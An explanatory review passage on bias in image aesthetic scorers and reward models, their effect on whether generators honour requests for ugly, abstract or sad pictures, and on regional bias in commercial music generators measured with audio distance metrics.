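Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women to the male gaze, the long habit in Western art of depicting women for the pleasure of male viewers. The captions fit that reading but don't establish it. About half of the high-scoring images come from just 25 websites, many of which photographers and illustrators use to show or sell their work. Women might be common there because they sit for more professional portraits, and the predictor could be giving high scores for the lighting. The WikiArt scores also complicate the idea, since only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, a far lower rate than for portraits.

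### Three sets of raters

Schuhmann trained the released version on three collections of ratings. The largest, AVA, comes from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and vote on each other's pictures. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, or SAC, contains AI-generated pictures that volunteers made and rated through a chat bot. Schuhmann added the third, LAION-Logos, a set of logos and similar images from the web, to make the predictor better at rating pictures that contain text.

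| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Contest voters | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Weight of one rating, if an AVA vote counts as 1 | 1 | about 175 | about 142 |

The last row follows from how Schuhmann combined the data. Each image has one training score, the average of its ratings, and he included each collection once because that suited his "subjective taste". About 210 voters rated each contest image, while a single volunteer usually rated each SAC image. The 50 most active SAC volunteers gave 87.4% of its ratings, so they set roughly 30% of the predictor's training scores. The photographers, who cast about 54 million contest votes, set 60% of the scores.

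SAC's documentation warns that these volunteers were mostly open-source AI developers and hobbyists from the United States and Europe, whose taste would lean towards science, fantasy and the "nerdy". They rated pictures made from their own community's prompts, so their community also determined the range of subjects. *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* notes that the volunteers agreed to place their prompts, pictures and ratings in the public domain. The contest photographers never consented to the use of their pictures or votes.

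Less is known about the contest voters. Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers for *Models All The Way Down*. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities. The most active members may not be typical, but an English-language photography site between 2002 and 2012 would have drawn most of its voters from similar places. Taylor and colleagues found nothing that identifies the 18 raters for LAION-Logos. They could find only a one-sentence description and an unlisted video, which they reached through an old chat message.

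In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna argues that such rating systems spread the taste of people with computers, internet access and an interest in machine-made art. He proposes adding raters from the Global South and people who rarely use computers. This would change the average ratings, but the predictor would still give each picture the same score for everybody.

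### What averaging removed

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) published the full spread of the 78 to 549 votes that each photograph in *AVA* received, because an average conceals whether the voters agreed. Among photographs with similar averages, they found that those with conventional styles and subjects tended to get similar votes, while the divisive ones were more often "edgy" or open to interpretation. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with an unusually wide spread, apparently because many voters found it funny and others found it rude.

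Schuhmann's training data keeps only the average, 5.46. A pleasant sunset that everyone rates 5 or 6 has about the same average, so the predictor cannot learn that "Faceless" had admirers. Averaging also limits how high a divisive picture can score. If half the voters give a photograph 2, the other half would have to give it 11 for the average to reach 6.5, and the scale stops at 10. A strict cut-off at 6.5 would therefore exclude the photograph however much the other half loved it.

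Taste doesn't explain all the disagreement in AVA, though. Murray and colleagues found that contests with no theme produced some of the most uniform votes, and suggested that in themed contests people also disagree about whether an entry fits the theme. They also identified the unconventional pictures by looking through examples rather than with a formal test. Even so, the spread of AVA votes was Schuhmann's only record of divided opinion, because most images in SAC and LAION-Logos have a single rating.

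Schuhmann also used the scores without regard to the contest themes. Contest members judged each photograph against others on the same theme, and Murray and colleagues found that contests on themes such as "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" received some of the lowest average votes. A photograph could win the "Despair" contest and still have a modest score. Because Schuhmann pooled the contests and treated every vote as an answer to how much someone liked the picture, the predictor learned to score grim subjects lower.

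### Is it Western taste?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes, which they call an imperial gaze. The raters' backgrounds and the list of the 177 highest-scoring works make this plausible. But European objects don't score higher than objects from elsewhere, as they should if the predictor mainly favoured Western makers. The median score is 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts and 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have revered for centuries, has the lowest median in the museum, below Egyptian and ancient West Asian art, and no medieval work reaches 6.5.

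These departments consist largely of three-dimensional objects, such as vases, masks and reliquaries. Museums usually photograph them against a plain background, and the predictor scores the photograph. It learned from contest entries, among which a pot on a grey backdrop would probably have done badly regardless of who made it. Even the absence of African, ancient American and Oceanian works from the top group is weak evidence that culture affects the scores. Only 1 in 37,709 works of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5, and at that rate a department of 6,191 works would most likely have none. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern.

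Flatness and realism can't fully explain the scores. All 60 of the high-scoring works in the Asian department are Japanese. The museum also owns many Chinese landscape paintings, which are just as flat and often show mountains, but none reached 6.5. This could reflect a Western preference, since Hokusai and Hiroshige are far better known to Western audiences than most Chinese painters. It could also be because many old scrolls have darkened and CLIP normally crops a picture to a square, which removes most of a long scroll.

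Taylor and colleagues attribute the success of the Japanese prints to a long Western fascination with "eastern" art. The fascination is real, but this explanation makes the theory hard to test, because high and low scores alike for non-Western art now count as evidence of Western taste. A better test, which the museum's departments are too mixed to provide, would compare similar pictures from several traditions, such as Mughal miniatures and European watercolours of the same size, photographed in the same way.

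Picasso, Warhol and Cortès are all Western artists, but in the WikiArt results the predictor strongly prefers Cortès, whose pictures look most like attractive photographs. Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name for what it measures. Realism isn't culturally neutral, since Western critics long treated faithful imitation of the visible world as a main test of painting. A scorer that rewards realism will give lower scores to art from traditions that deliberately flatten or stylise, even if its raters had no opinion of those traditions.

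A threshold of 6.5 would remove nearly all the museum's images, Western or not. Stable Diffusion's threshold of 5 is much milder, but only four of the museum's 19 departments have a median score above it: European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and the Robert Lehman Collection, a private collection. In each of the others, at least half the images would fail. A developer using this threshold would therefore lose many masks and manuscripts, though most of the Picassos would pass, since their median is 5.51.

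### What happens when only the pixels change

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) tested the predictor and three reward models (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2). Comparing pictures of different people mixes up skin colour with pose, lighting and background, so Xu used photographs of 210 real faces and changed only the skin, making it slightly lighter or darker in six steps. A scorer that favours light skin should give higher scores as the skin gets lighter. Under LAION's predictor and PickScore, the original photograph scored near the top, and changes in either direction lowered the score.

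Xu calls this a fidelity preference, meaning a preference for the unaltered image, not for images that follow a user's request. To test whether skin was the cause, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. LAION's predictor lowered the score by 0.81 times as much as it did for the change to skin, a difference within the margin of error. It also penalised shifts in hue and, at the strengths Xu tested, penalised blur about six times as heavily as the changes to skin.

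The title's claim fits some of the scorers better than others. Only LAION's predictor penalised all four kinds of change. PickScore penalised three but rewarded strong blur, ImageReward clearly penalised only blur, and HPSv2 penalised none, with scores that barely changed in most cases. Even LAION's predictor slightly favoured lighter skin on real faces.

In Xu's test on computer-generated faces, by contrast, the predictor appeared to strongly prefer darker skin. Picking the highest-scoring of four generated faces shifted the selected skin tone by about one step on a six-step medical scale, but the shift disappeared with real photographs. Xu attributes the apparent preference to the image generator, which probably changed other details of the picture along with the skin tone.

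Xu's results don't contradict Taylor and colleagues' findings about which captions pass a filter, how paintings rank or who supplied the ratings. Xu acknowledges that lightening faces tests none of these. Skin lightness is also only one of the features by which people perceive race. Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning Asian or African people were more likely to pass the filter than those mentioning Europeans, and suggested that the predictor might rate pictures of Asian and African people more highly. If it does, Xu's results make it unlikely that the reason is a preference for darker skin itself.

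Xu regards the two audits as independent evidence that the predictor measures photographic realism. That evidence is fairly weak, since a penalty for altering a photograph doesn't show that the predictor prefers photographs to paintings. The penalty for blur is more directly relevant to artistic style. It supports the Krea 2 team's concern that a scorer may reject softness an artist intended, and AVA's list of photographic styles includes both soft focus and motion blur.

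## Image reward models and requests for ugly, abstract or sad pictures

LAION's predictor scores pictures without the user's prompt, so it scores an accidental blur the same way as a requested one. An image reward model can usually distinguish them, in principle, because its input includes both the prompt and the picture. If someone asks for a murky, badly lit photograph of a kitchen, a murky picture should score higher than a clear, well-lit one. People whose taste differs from the average rater's depend on this, because asking is their main way to get the picture they want.

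### Asking for a bad picture on purpose

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models' scores reflect requests for ugly, abstract or sad pictures. Their position paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, was first released in 2025 as *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 12 qualities from VisionReward, a scoring system whose rating guidelines describe good and bad results for qualities such as clarity, colour, lighting and emotion. For each caption, they picked two to four of the qualities at random and had a language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite the caption to ask for the results the guidelines describe as bad. For example, a request for a dog on a beach might become one for a blurred dog in muddy colours.

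Ten image generators each made one picture from the plain prompt and one from the unflattering prompt. Guo and colleagues gave reward models both pictures with the unflattering prompt and recorded which picture scored higher. The right answer was the picture that better matched the unflattering prompt. This was usually the one made from it, but not always, because some generators did not follow that prompt.

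Qwen3-VL also decided which picture matched better, and the test left out ties. In a check of 40 sampled cases, its decisions agreed with the average answer of 18 people 92.3% of the time, again excluding ties. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and left out pictures that might upset people, so it provides little evidence about how well Qwen3-VL judges pictures of grief or horror. Qwen3-VL had also written the prompts it was judging, which is another weakness.

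| Scorer | Whose choices it mainly learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No preference data | 0.965 |
| CLIP-L | No preference data | 0.913 |
| GPT-5-Chat | General chatbot, for comparison | 0.853 |
| PickScore | Users of a web app | 0.851 |
| HPS | Users of a Discord chat server | 0.835 |
| ImageReward | Contract workers | 0.762 |
| MPS | Recruited raters | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | Contract workers | 0.565 |
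| HPSv3 | Recruited raters, plus some users | 0.381 |

Only HPSv3 scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, and only HPSv2.1 came close to it. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat. But all six reward models did worse than CLIP and BLIP, which match pictures with text and were not trained on people's preferences. Several of the six started from CLIP or BLIP, so preference training probably made them worse at recognising an unflattering request. HPSv3 started from an earlier Qwen model, and the test did not include an untuned version of that model for comparison.

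The accuracies are easy to misread. Judging by the paper's other statistics, the picture made from the unflattering prompt was the right answer about nine times out of ten, so a scorer that always chose the uglier picture would do about as well as CLIP. Guo and colleagues also report a measure that corrects for this imbalance, on which guessing again scores 0.5. BLIP scores 0.888, CLIP 0.810, PickScore 0.713, HPSv2.1 0.534 and HPSv3 0.385, so the untuned models still lead and HPSv3 is still last.

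### The raters' instructions

HPSv2.1 is an update of HPSv2. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, told raters to rank a more appealing and better-made picture above one that matched the prompt more closely. In one example from the guide, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and a good picture in which the horns came out as elf ears should rank above a blurry, malformed one. When two pictures were about equally appealing, raters were to give the prompt more weight.

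That advice is sensible when the blur is a mistake, but it favours the wrong picture when the user has asked for blur. A model trained on the resulting choices will tend to make the same error.

Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove many style words from the prompts before anyone generated or rated the pictures. For example, a request for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis in the style of two named artists became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. They did this because about 15% of the original prompts named the same illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, and some asked for contradictory styles. But it meant that raters less often had to choose between the style a user wanted and a more attractive picture in another style.

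Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) told raters for *HPSv3* to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match with the text. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the ImageReward instructions, which listed match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. Harmlessness could count against a picture of a battlefield.

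The two best reward models in the test, PickScore and HPS, were trained on choices made by people using image generators. A user who wanted a murky kitchen would presumably pick the murky one, whereas a hired rater has no stake in the request. This may explain part of the difference, but the reward models also differ in their underlying models and training images. HPSv3 did worst, even though about a third of its training pairs also came from users.

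### Who the raters were

Ma and colleagues recruited raters through a crowdsourcing company, including students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Of the raters, 88.95% were aged 18 to 40 and 56% were women. The published profile gives no nationalities. Ma and colleagues present the group's youth as an advantage, saying it captures "the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers".

Candidate raters had to show 80% agreement with professional artists by matching at least 16 of 20 answers from comparisons that 20 artists had judged. The artists agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, so the test selected people who shared the artists' majority view. The requirement of more than 95% confidence among the raters applies to only 652,000 (43%) of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs. The rest came from Pick-a-Pic (350,000), HPSv2's data (250,000), Midjourney users (150,000)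 and ImageReward (120,000).

HPSv2's raters were 57 contractors, including seven who checked the others' work. Fifty of the 57 were 35 or younger, and none had specialised training in art appreciation. The labellers earned 20 yuan an hour. Their guide warned that machine translation might garble names in the prompts, so at least some of them read translated prompts. The pay and the translation suggest that many were in China, although Wu and colleagues don't say so. The photographers and AI enthusiasts behind LAION's predictor were mostly in North America and Europe, so the two scorers probably reflect the tastes of quite different populations. But HPSv2's raters had little influence on what the pictures depicted, because the prompts came from COCO and a database of requests to Stable Diffusion.

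PickScore's raters are harder to describe. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) presents its dataset as choices logged from web app users who agreed to share them under anonymised identifiers. Wu and colleagues object that this anonymity makes bias hard to study. They also found that just 4.7% of the distinct prompts, each appearing more than 50 times, accounted for 34.9% of the records. A small share of prompts therefore has a large influence on the scores. A later version of the dataset, with 851,293 pairs, is still in use in *FestDPO* (2026), which tunes fast image generators.

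Anonymous identifiers let researchers group choices by person, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) did for the 631 most active users. HPSv2's data doesn't allow this because it doesn't track who made each choice. *ImageReward* (2023) includes the instruction document for its raters, whom Wu and colleagues describe as contract workers.

### Angry and sad faces

Emotion was one of the 12 qualities in the main test, and Guo and colleagues also examined it separately. They used Google's image generator Nano Banana to make pictures of happy people, then to edit each picture so that the people looked angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as possible. A reward model then scored the happy and unhappy versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion.

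| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher than the angry one 81% of the time. An angry face isn't a technical fault like blur or clutter, so a preference for picture quality can't easily explain this result. HPSv2 usually gave the matching face the higher score, so not every scorer trained on hired raters' choices has a bias this strong.

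Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux Dev tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. They used BLIP to rate how well each generator's faces showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both. When the prompt mentioned a negative emotion only once, DanceFlux often drew a neutral or even cheerful face.

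### What tuning does to the generator

Guo and colleagues compared tuned generators with the models they came from to see whether tuning makes them less likely to produce unflattering pictures. In the table, a success means the picture made from the unflattering prompt matched that prompt better than the ordinary picture did. The last column gives HPSv3's average scores for the ordinary and unflattering pictures, both scored against the plain prompt. A larger drop from the first to the second means the generator departed further from conventional good looks.

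| Generator | Tuned towards | Success rate | HPSv3 score, ordinary → unflattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting model | 56% | 12.2 → 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 36% | 13.9 → 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 60% | 13.0 → 10.2 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste | 78% | 12.1 → 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Starting model | 72% | 8.5 → 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 58% | 11.3 → 7.1 |
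| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting model | 71% | 11.7 → 6.5 |
| The same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 72% | 11.5 → 6.6 |
| The same, PickScore version | PickScore | 69% | 13.5 → 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 99% | 12.1 → 2.7 |

DanceFlux and Playground succeeded significantly less often than their starting models. The PickScore version's success rate was not significantly lower, but its unflattering pictures scored 10.7 on HPSv3, compared with 6.5 for its starting model. Even a slight advantage over the ordinary picture counts as a success, so a generator can succeed by making the scene a little duller while keeping most of the polish.

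FLUX.1 Krea did best among the Flux models. This fits Krea's argument against averaging everyone's taste, but Krea also started from a rawer model than Flux Dev, which had probably already had some aesthetic tuning. FLUX.1 Krea may have done better simply because it had less polish to begin with.

Guo and colleagues also had DanceFlux and Krea redraw pictures that Nano Banana had successfully made ugly, using the same unflattering prompt at half strength. Both models made the pictures less ugly, and the HPSv3 score rose by 3.13 points for DanceFlux and 2.18 for Krea.

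### Matisse's low score

Guo and colleagues also had reward models score real art, using factual captions that Qwen3-VL wrote for each work. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, a 1904 painting of bathers in unnatural colours, scored 1.73 on HPSv3 even though the prompt asked for Fauvism. Typical high-scoring images get about 15. Roughly 10,000 paintings in many styles averaged 5.86, which placed them tenth in a list with eleven image generators. Deliberately rough photographs by professionals also ranked below many of the generators.

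HPSv3 uses photographs to represent the upper limit of image quality. Ma and colleagues collected about 5 million real images, mostly photographs, and kept the 58,000 that scored highest on an aesthetic model they had trained for the purpose. They trained their own model because they thought LAION's predictor scored oil paintings too highly. Their raters then compared the chosen photographs with generated pictures of the same scenes.

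But the average score for the paintings is weaker evidence than it looks. HPSv3 is trained on comparisons between pictures made for the same prompt, and only the difference between their scores matters. Adding 5 points to the score of every picture for one prompt wouldn't change any of the votes it predicts. So the scores of paintings and generated pictures with different captions may not be on the same scale.

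The same point weakens Guo and colleagues' argument that generators tuned on these scores will learn to avoid low-scoring styles, whatever the reason for the low score. The common tuning method compares a batch of images for one prompt, so a low score does no harm if every image in the batch gets one. It matters only if a faithful Fauvist picture scores below a glossier one for the same request. The paired tests come closer to measuring that and are the stronger evidence against HPSv3.

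### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied which features of a face most affect its score. They first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and then all of them rated how attractive each face was. Among the real photographs, where image quality should vary little, both groups tended to rank more attractive faces higher. The tendency was weaker in the group that ranked by quality, so asking people to judge quality instead of preference reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

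They then altered 40 features one at a time in 100 faces, making 16,000 pictures, and checked which changes went with higher scores. For four of the five reward models, the feature most strongly correlated with the score was the one labelled "attractive", at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It ranked fourth for ImageReward, whose instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste, and wasn't in the top five for LAION's predictor or untuned CLIP. This suggests the reward models picked up the bias from people's choices. The "attractive" label also reflects somebody's taste, so the test shows agreement with one idea of beauty.

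The bias can override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the adjustment should in theory have improved the match with the prompt. In a separate experiment, tuning generators on reward scores made the faces they produced younger and more often female.

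Mannering and colleagues can reduce the bias by estimating how attractive a face is and adjusting the picture's score accordingly. For pictures from one recent generator, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction works only for a bias that someone has identified and can measure, so a preference for a certain kind of lighting would need its own detector.

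### Wide noses and narrow lips

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, asked whether it is hard to get image models to draw features that people stereotypically consider unattractive. They had GPT-4 list positive, negative and neutral descriptions of faces, bodies and style, and turned these into 1,496 prompts about men, women and non-binary people. They then generated 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite. Sixty women aged 20 to 35 living in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures.

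Pictures matched prompts with negative descriptions about as well as they matched other prompts, and pictures of women with negative traits matched best of all, so the ratings don't show a general failure to draw "ugly" features. Dinkar and colleagues did notice individual failures, such as pictures of women with full lips for the prompt "a woman with narrow lips". These mixed results are compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that the base version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium met most unflattering requests.

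The study found clearer patterns in what the models drew when the prompt left details unspecified. Raters placed 86.5% of the pictures in the three lightest of six skin-tone categories and 74% in the 18 to 34 age range. The study did not compare tuned and untuned models, so these defaults could come from the training images, later tuning or both.

Dinkar and colleagues also criticise negative prompts, which are lists of things the generator should avoid. Some developers recommend lists that include "ugly" and "disfigured" alongside faults such as extra limbs, so users who copy them push their pictures further towards conventional beauty. Guo and colleagues used related methods for the opposite purpose, to steer generators away from polish. Their results were sometimes better than Nano Banana's, but the settings needed careful adjustment.

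### When a request should override the majority's taste

A generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and the majority's taste is a reasonable guess. Wu and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that people's average preference reflects a general tendency even though individuals differ. In their test, one rater's choices matched another's 78.1% of the time, while HPSv2 predicted the recorded preferences 83.3% of the time. If a developer knows nothing else about a user, the average is probably a better guide than any single rater's taste.

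Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists, but deny that it should override a user's request. A request is direct evidence of what that user wants, while the votes only show what other people prefer. An unwanted default is also easier for a user to correct than an ignored request. Someone who finds a default picture too gloomy can ask for a brighter one, but someone who asked for a gloomy picture and got a cheerful one has already tried asking. OpenAI's written guidance lets a user's request override its stylistic defaults, while HPSv2's rating guide puts appeal above the request.

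The reply is convincing for the requests in Guo and colleagues' test, which specified the desired flaws, but real requests can be less clear. Someone who asks for an ugly Christmas jumper probably wants a sharp, well-lit picture of an ugly jumper, so blurring the photograph as well would be a mistake. Developers may also have reasons to limit gruesome images. Guo and colleagues make an exception for truly unsafe output, but argue that a picture that opposes war by showing its horrors isn't unsafe. When they asked five generators for such a picture, DanceFlux produced a clean scene with a warm mood, and HPSv3 scored it highest of the five.

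Nano Banana's results strongly suggest that a generator can obey unusual requests without getting worse at ordinary ones, which weakens one defence of the majority default. Its ordinary pictures scored about as well on HPSv3 as Flux Dev's, and it met 99% of the unflattering requests. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 also drew an unattractive face when Mannering and colleagues asked for one, although four reward models scored the result below a flawed but pretty face from a 2022 generator. Google hasn't released Nano Banana's weights, so outsiders can't easily find out which training choices led to its results.

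A model's ability to follow explicit requests doesn't help users who don't realise they need to make them. Guo and colleagues list hieratic scale among the patterns that image models usually avoid. It means drawing important figures larger than others regardless of distance, and Egyptian and Byzantine artists used it routinely. A user from a tradition that still uses it might ask for a saint among worshippers without mentioning size, because they assume the saint will be larger. The generator will then use its default scale instead.

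## Commercial music generators compared across 79 countries

Asking for a style by name helps only if the generator has learned that style, which depends first on the recordings in its training data. The companies behind the best-known music generators don't disclose their training data. Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* summarises an investigation by The Atlantic, which found four collections with more than 21 million recordings circulating among AI developers. For most of these collections, outsiders don't know which companies have used them. Researchers have instead counted what public music datasets contain and compared generated songs with real ones from the same countries.

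### What the public datasets contain

In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) reviewed 152 papers that presented music datasets, totalling over a million hours of audio. They attributed 14.6% of the hours to genres from the Global South, which they defined as Africa, Latin America, South Asia, the Middle East, Central Asia and Oceania. They defined the Global North as Europe, North America and East Asia, so Korean pop counts as northern and Australian rock as southern. East Asia accounts for about a quarter of the hours, and counting it as part of the South would raise the South's share to 39%.

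The South's 14.6% share also rests on less audio than it seems to. The hours listed by genre in the paper's appendix add up to 1.1 million, but those listed by region add up to only about 11,500. Mehta and colleagues left out another 5,772 hours, half the regional total, for lack of detail on genre or region. Depending on how much of that music came from the South, the South's share could be anywhere from 9% to 43%. MBZUAI's *Identifying bias in generative music models*, an article from the researchers' university, gives another of the group's figures, 5.7% for non-Western genres. The exact share is uncertain, but African music is clearly scarce, with 27.5 hours in the regional count compared with 6,128 from Europe.

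### From an artist's biography to a song

Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tested four commercial generators: Suno, Udio, Riffusion and Mureka, the last from the Chinese company Kunlun. Their dataset, GlobalDISCO, contains about 73,000 generated songs in 147 languages and 93,000 real tracks for comparison. They built it in five steps:

1. They collected 148,000 artists from MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia, whose entries gave a home area and linked to a biography. Where an entry had no Wikipedia link, they searched English Wikipedia.
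2. They matched the artists to YouTube tracks listed in LAION-DISCO-12M, one of the four collections in The Atlantic's report, and kept each artist's ten most viewed tracks. They dropped artists with only instrumental genres, which left 34,000.
3. They took at most 374 artists from any one country, so that countries with large music industries wouldn't swamp the rest.
4. Google's language model Gemini read each artist's profile and wrote a short description of the style, along with new lyrics. Where real lyrics were available, it imitated up to three samples.
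5. Each generator received the description and the lyrics. The final dataset covers the 9,300 artists for whom all four generators produced songs.

For one Turkish band, the description listed Turkish folk, Sufi and arabesque music, Anatolian rock and pop/rock, with male vocals and satirical lyrics. Because of the second step, the results apply to singing, and a gamelan ensemble listed only under instrumental genres would not be in the dataset.

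### Two ways to measure distance

Solak and colleagues used three embedding models, which turn each track into a list of numbers, much as CLIP does for pictures. PANNs classifies sounds, while CLAP and MuQ-MuLan match audio with text. For each country, the researchers measured how far the numbers for generated songs were from those for real songs.

The Fréchet audio distance treats each set of tracks as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the clouds' centres and spreads:

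FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

Here μ is the average of a set, Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes the spread, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the embedding were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose that number is tempo, and a country's real songs average 100 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 20, while the generated ones average 110 with a standard deviation of 8. The distance is 10² + 12² = 244, and more than half of it comes from the generated songs varying less than the real ones.

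The kernel audio distance compares tracks in pairs. Each pair gets a similarity between 0 and 1, and the distance is:

KAD = 100 × (average similarity among real tracks + average among generated tracks − 2 × average between the two sets)

If those averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, the distance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.7 − 1.2) = 10. Under both measures, a lower number means the generated songs are closer to the real ones.

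*KAD* (Chung, Eu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the kernel distance because real audio often doesn't follow a normal distribution and because the Fréchet distance is unreliable for small sets. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) found that the Fréchet distance generally falls as the number of samples grows. Sample size matters for GlobalDISCO because at least one country has only 75 generated songs across all four generators.

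### Northern America and Sub-Saharan Africa

The table gives the average kernel distance for seven of the 13 world regions, using the PANNs embeddings.

| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Latin America | 10.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
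| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The output of all four generators was further from the real music of Sub-Saharan Africa than from that of Northern America. Udio's distance from Sub-Saharan African music was about two-thirds larger than its distance from Northern American music, and Riffusion's was three times as large.

The Fréchet distances show a similar pattern. The two measures have different weaknesses, and neither easily explains a gap that appears under both. Small samples can inflate the Fréchet distance. The kernel distance by default adjusts its scale to the variety among the real tracks, which can make the generators seem to serve a country worse if its music is more uniform.

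The choice of generator matters about as much as the region. With MuQ-MuLan embeddings, Udio scored 8.8 for Sub-Saharan Africa, while Mureka scored 10.1 and Suno 10.2 for Northern America.

### The pull towards pop and rock

Solak and colleagues also checked what the poorly matched songs resembled, since a song can be unlike real soukous, the guitar-driven dance music of the Congo, without resembling anything else in particular. They took the six worst-scoring genres among those common in one country and rare elsewhere, and compared the generated songs with real examples of the genre and with real pop and rock.

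For five of the six genres, Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock than to the genre in the prompt. The same was true of Suno's songs for opera and the ghazal, a form of love poetry sung in South Asia. This is stronger evidence of a Western-centric default than the regional distances are, because it shows which genres the songs resembled instead. Mureka's results also suggest that a Chinese developer's model can have the same default.

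Some of the effect may come from the method, though. A regional genre could qualify with ten artists, or about 100 real tracks, while pop and rock are the two most common genres in the dataset. The small set inflates the Fréchet distance to the requested genre, which affects the published comparison because it averages Fréchet and kernel distances. The comparison also lacks a baseline for how well the embeddings separate real genres, such as the distances from half of the real ghazals to the other half and to real pop.

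The project page, *Bias beyond Borders*, has examples from four genres, each with the nearest real pop or rock track. One Suno prompt was "Congolese rumba, soukous, finger-picked guitar, Congolese guitar style". Human listeners confirmed that the examples had drifted from the artist's style, but the team had chosen them for that reason, so they don't show how often such drift happens. Two of the genres, Australian pub rock and Anatolian rock, are kinds of rock, and one Riffusion prompt listed "pop/rock" among its styles. Some similarity to rock is therefore expected in those cases, but not for opera or soukous.

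Listeners found a similar pull toward pop in a separate test on Chinese music. *SongSong* (2026) introduces a generator for SongCi, lyric poems of the Song dynasty set to music in a classical style. When listeners judged the songs as SongCi, they heard almost everything from two commercial systems, Suno and SkyMusic, as pop, and supplying real SongCi music as a reference did little to help. But they rated both commercial systems above the specialised one when judging the songs as ordinary music. A listener who didn't know the tradition would therefore have favoured the pop versions. The specialised system's developers ran the test, though they also reported the result that was unfavourable to their system.

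### Old recordings, short prompts and the embedding models

A large distance doesn't mean a song is bad. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that people may not be able to hear even a statistically significant difference in distance. Distance can also rise because a generated song is cleaner than the originals. Many well-known recordings of opera, soukous and pub rock are decades old, while generators tend to produce a modern studio sound.

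Gui and colleagues found that embeddings are sensitive to this kind of difference. Adding distortion or removing high frequencies changed the Fréchet distance, sharply for some embedding models. Distances based on CLAP correlated with listeners' ratings of recording quality as well as musical quality. So a faithful new soukous song could measure as far from a 1970s record and close to modern pop because of how it was recorded. The age of the recordings would also help explain why k-pop and southern hip hop, which are mostly recent, scored nearly as well as mainstream genres. Repeating the comparison with only recent reference tracks would test this.

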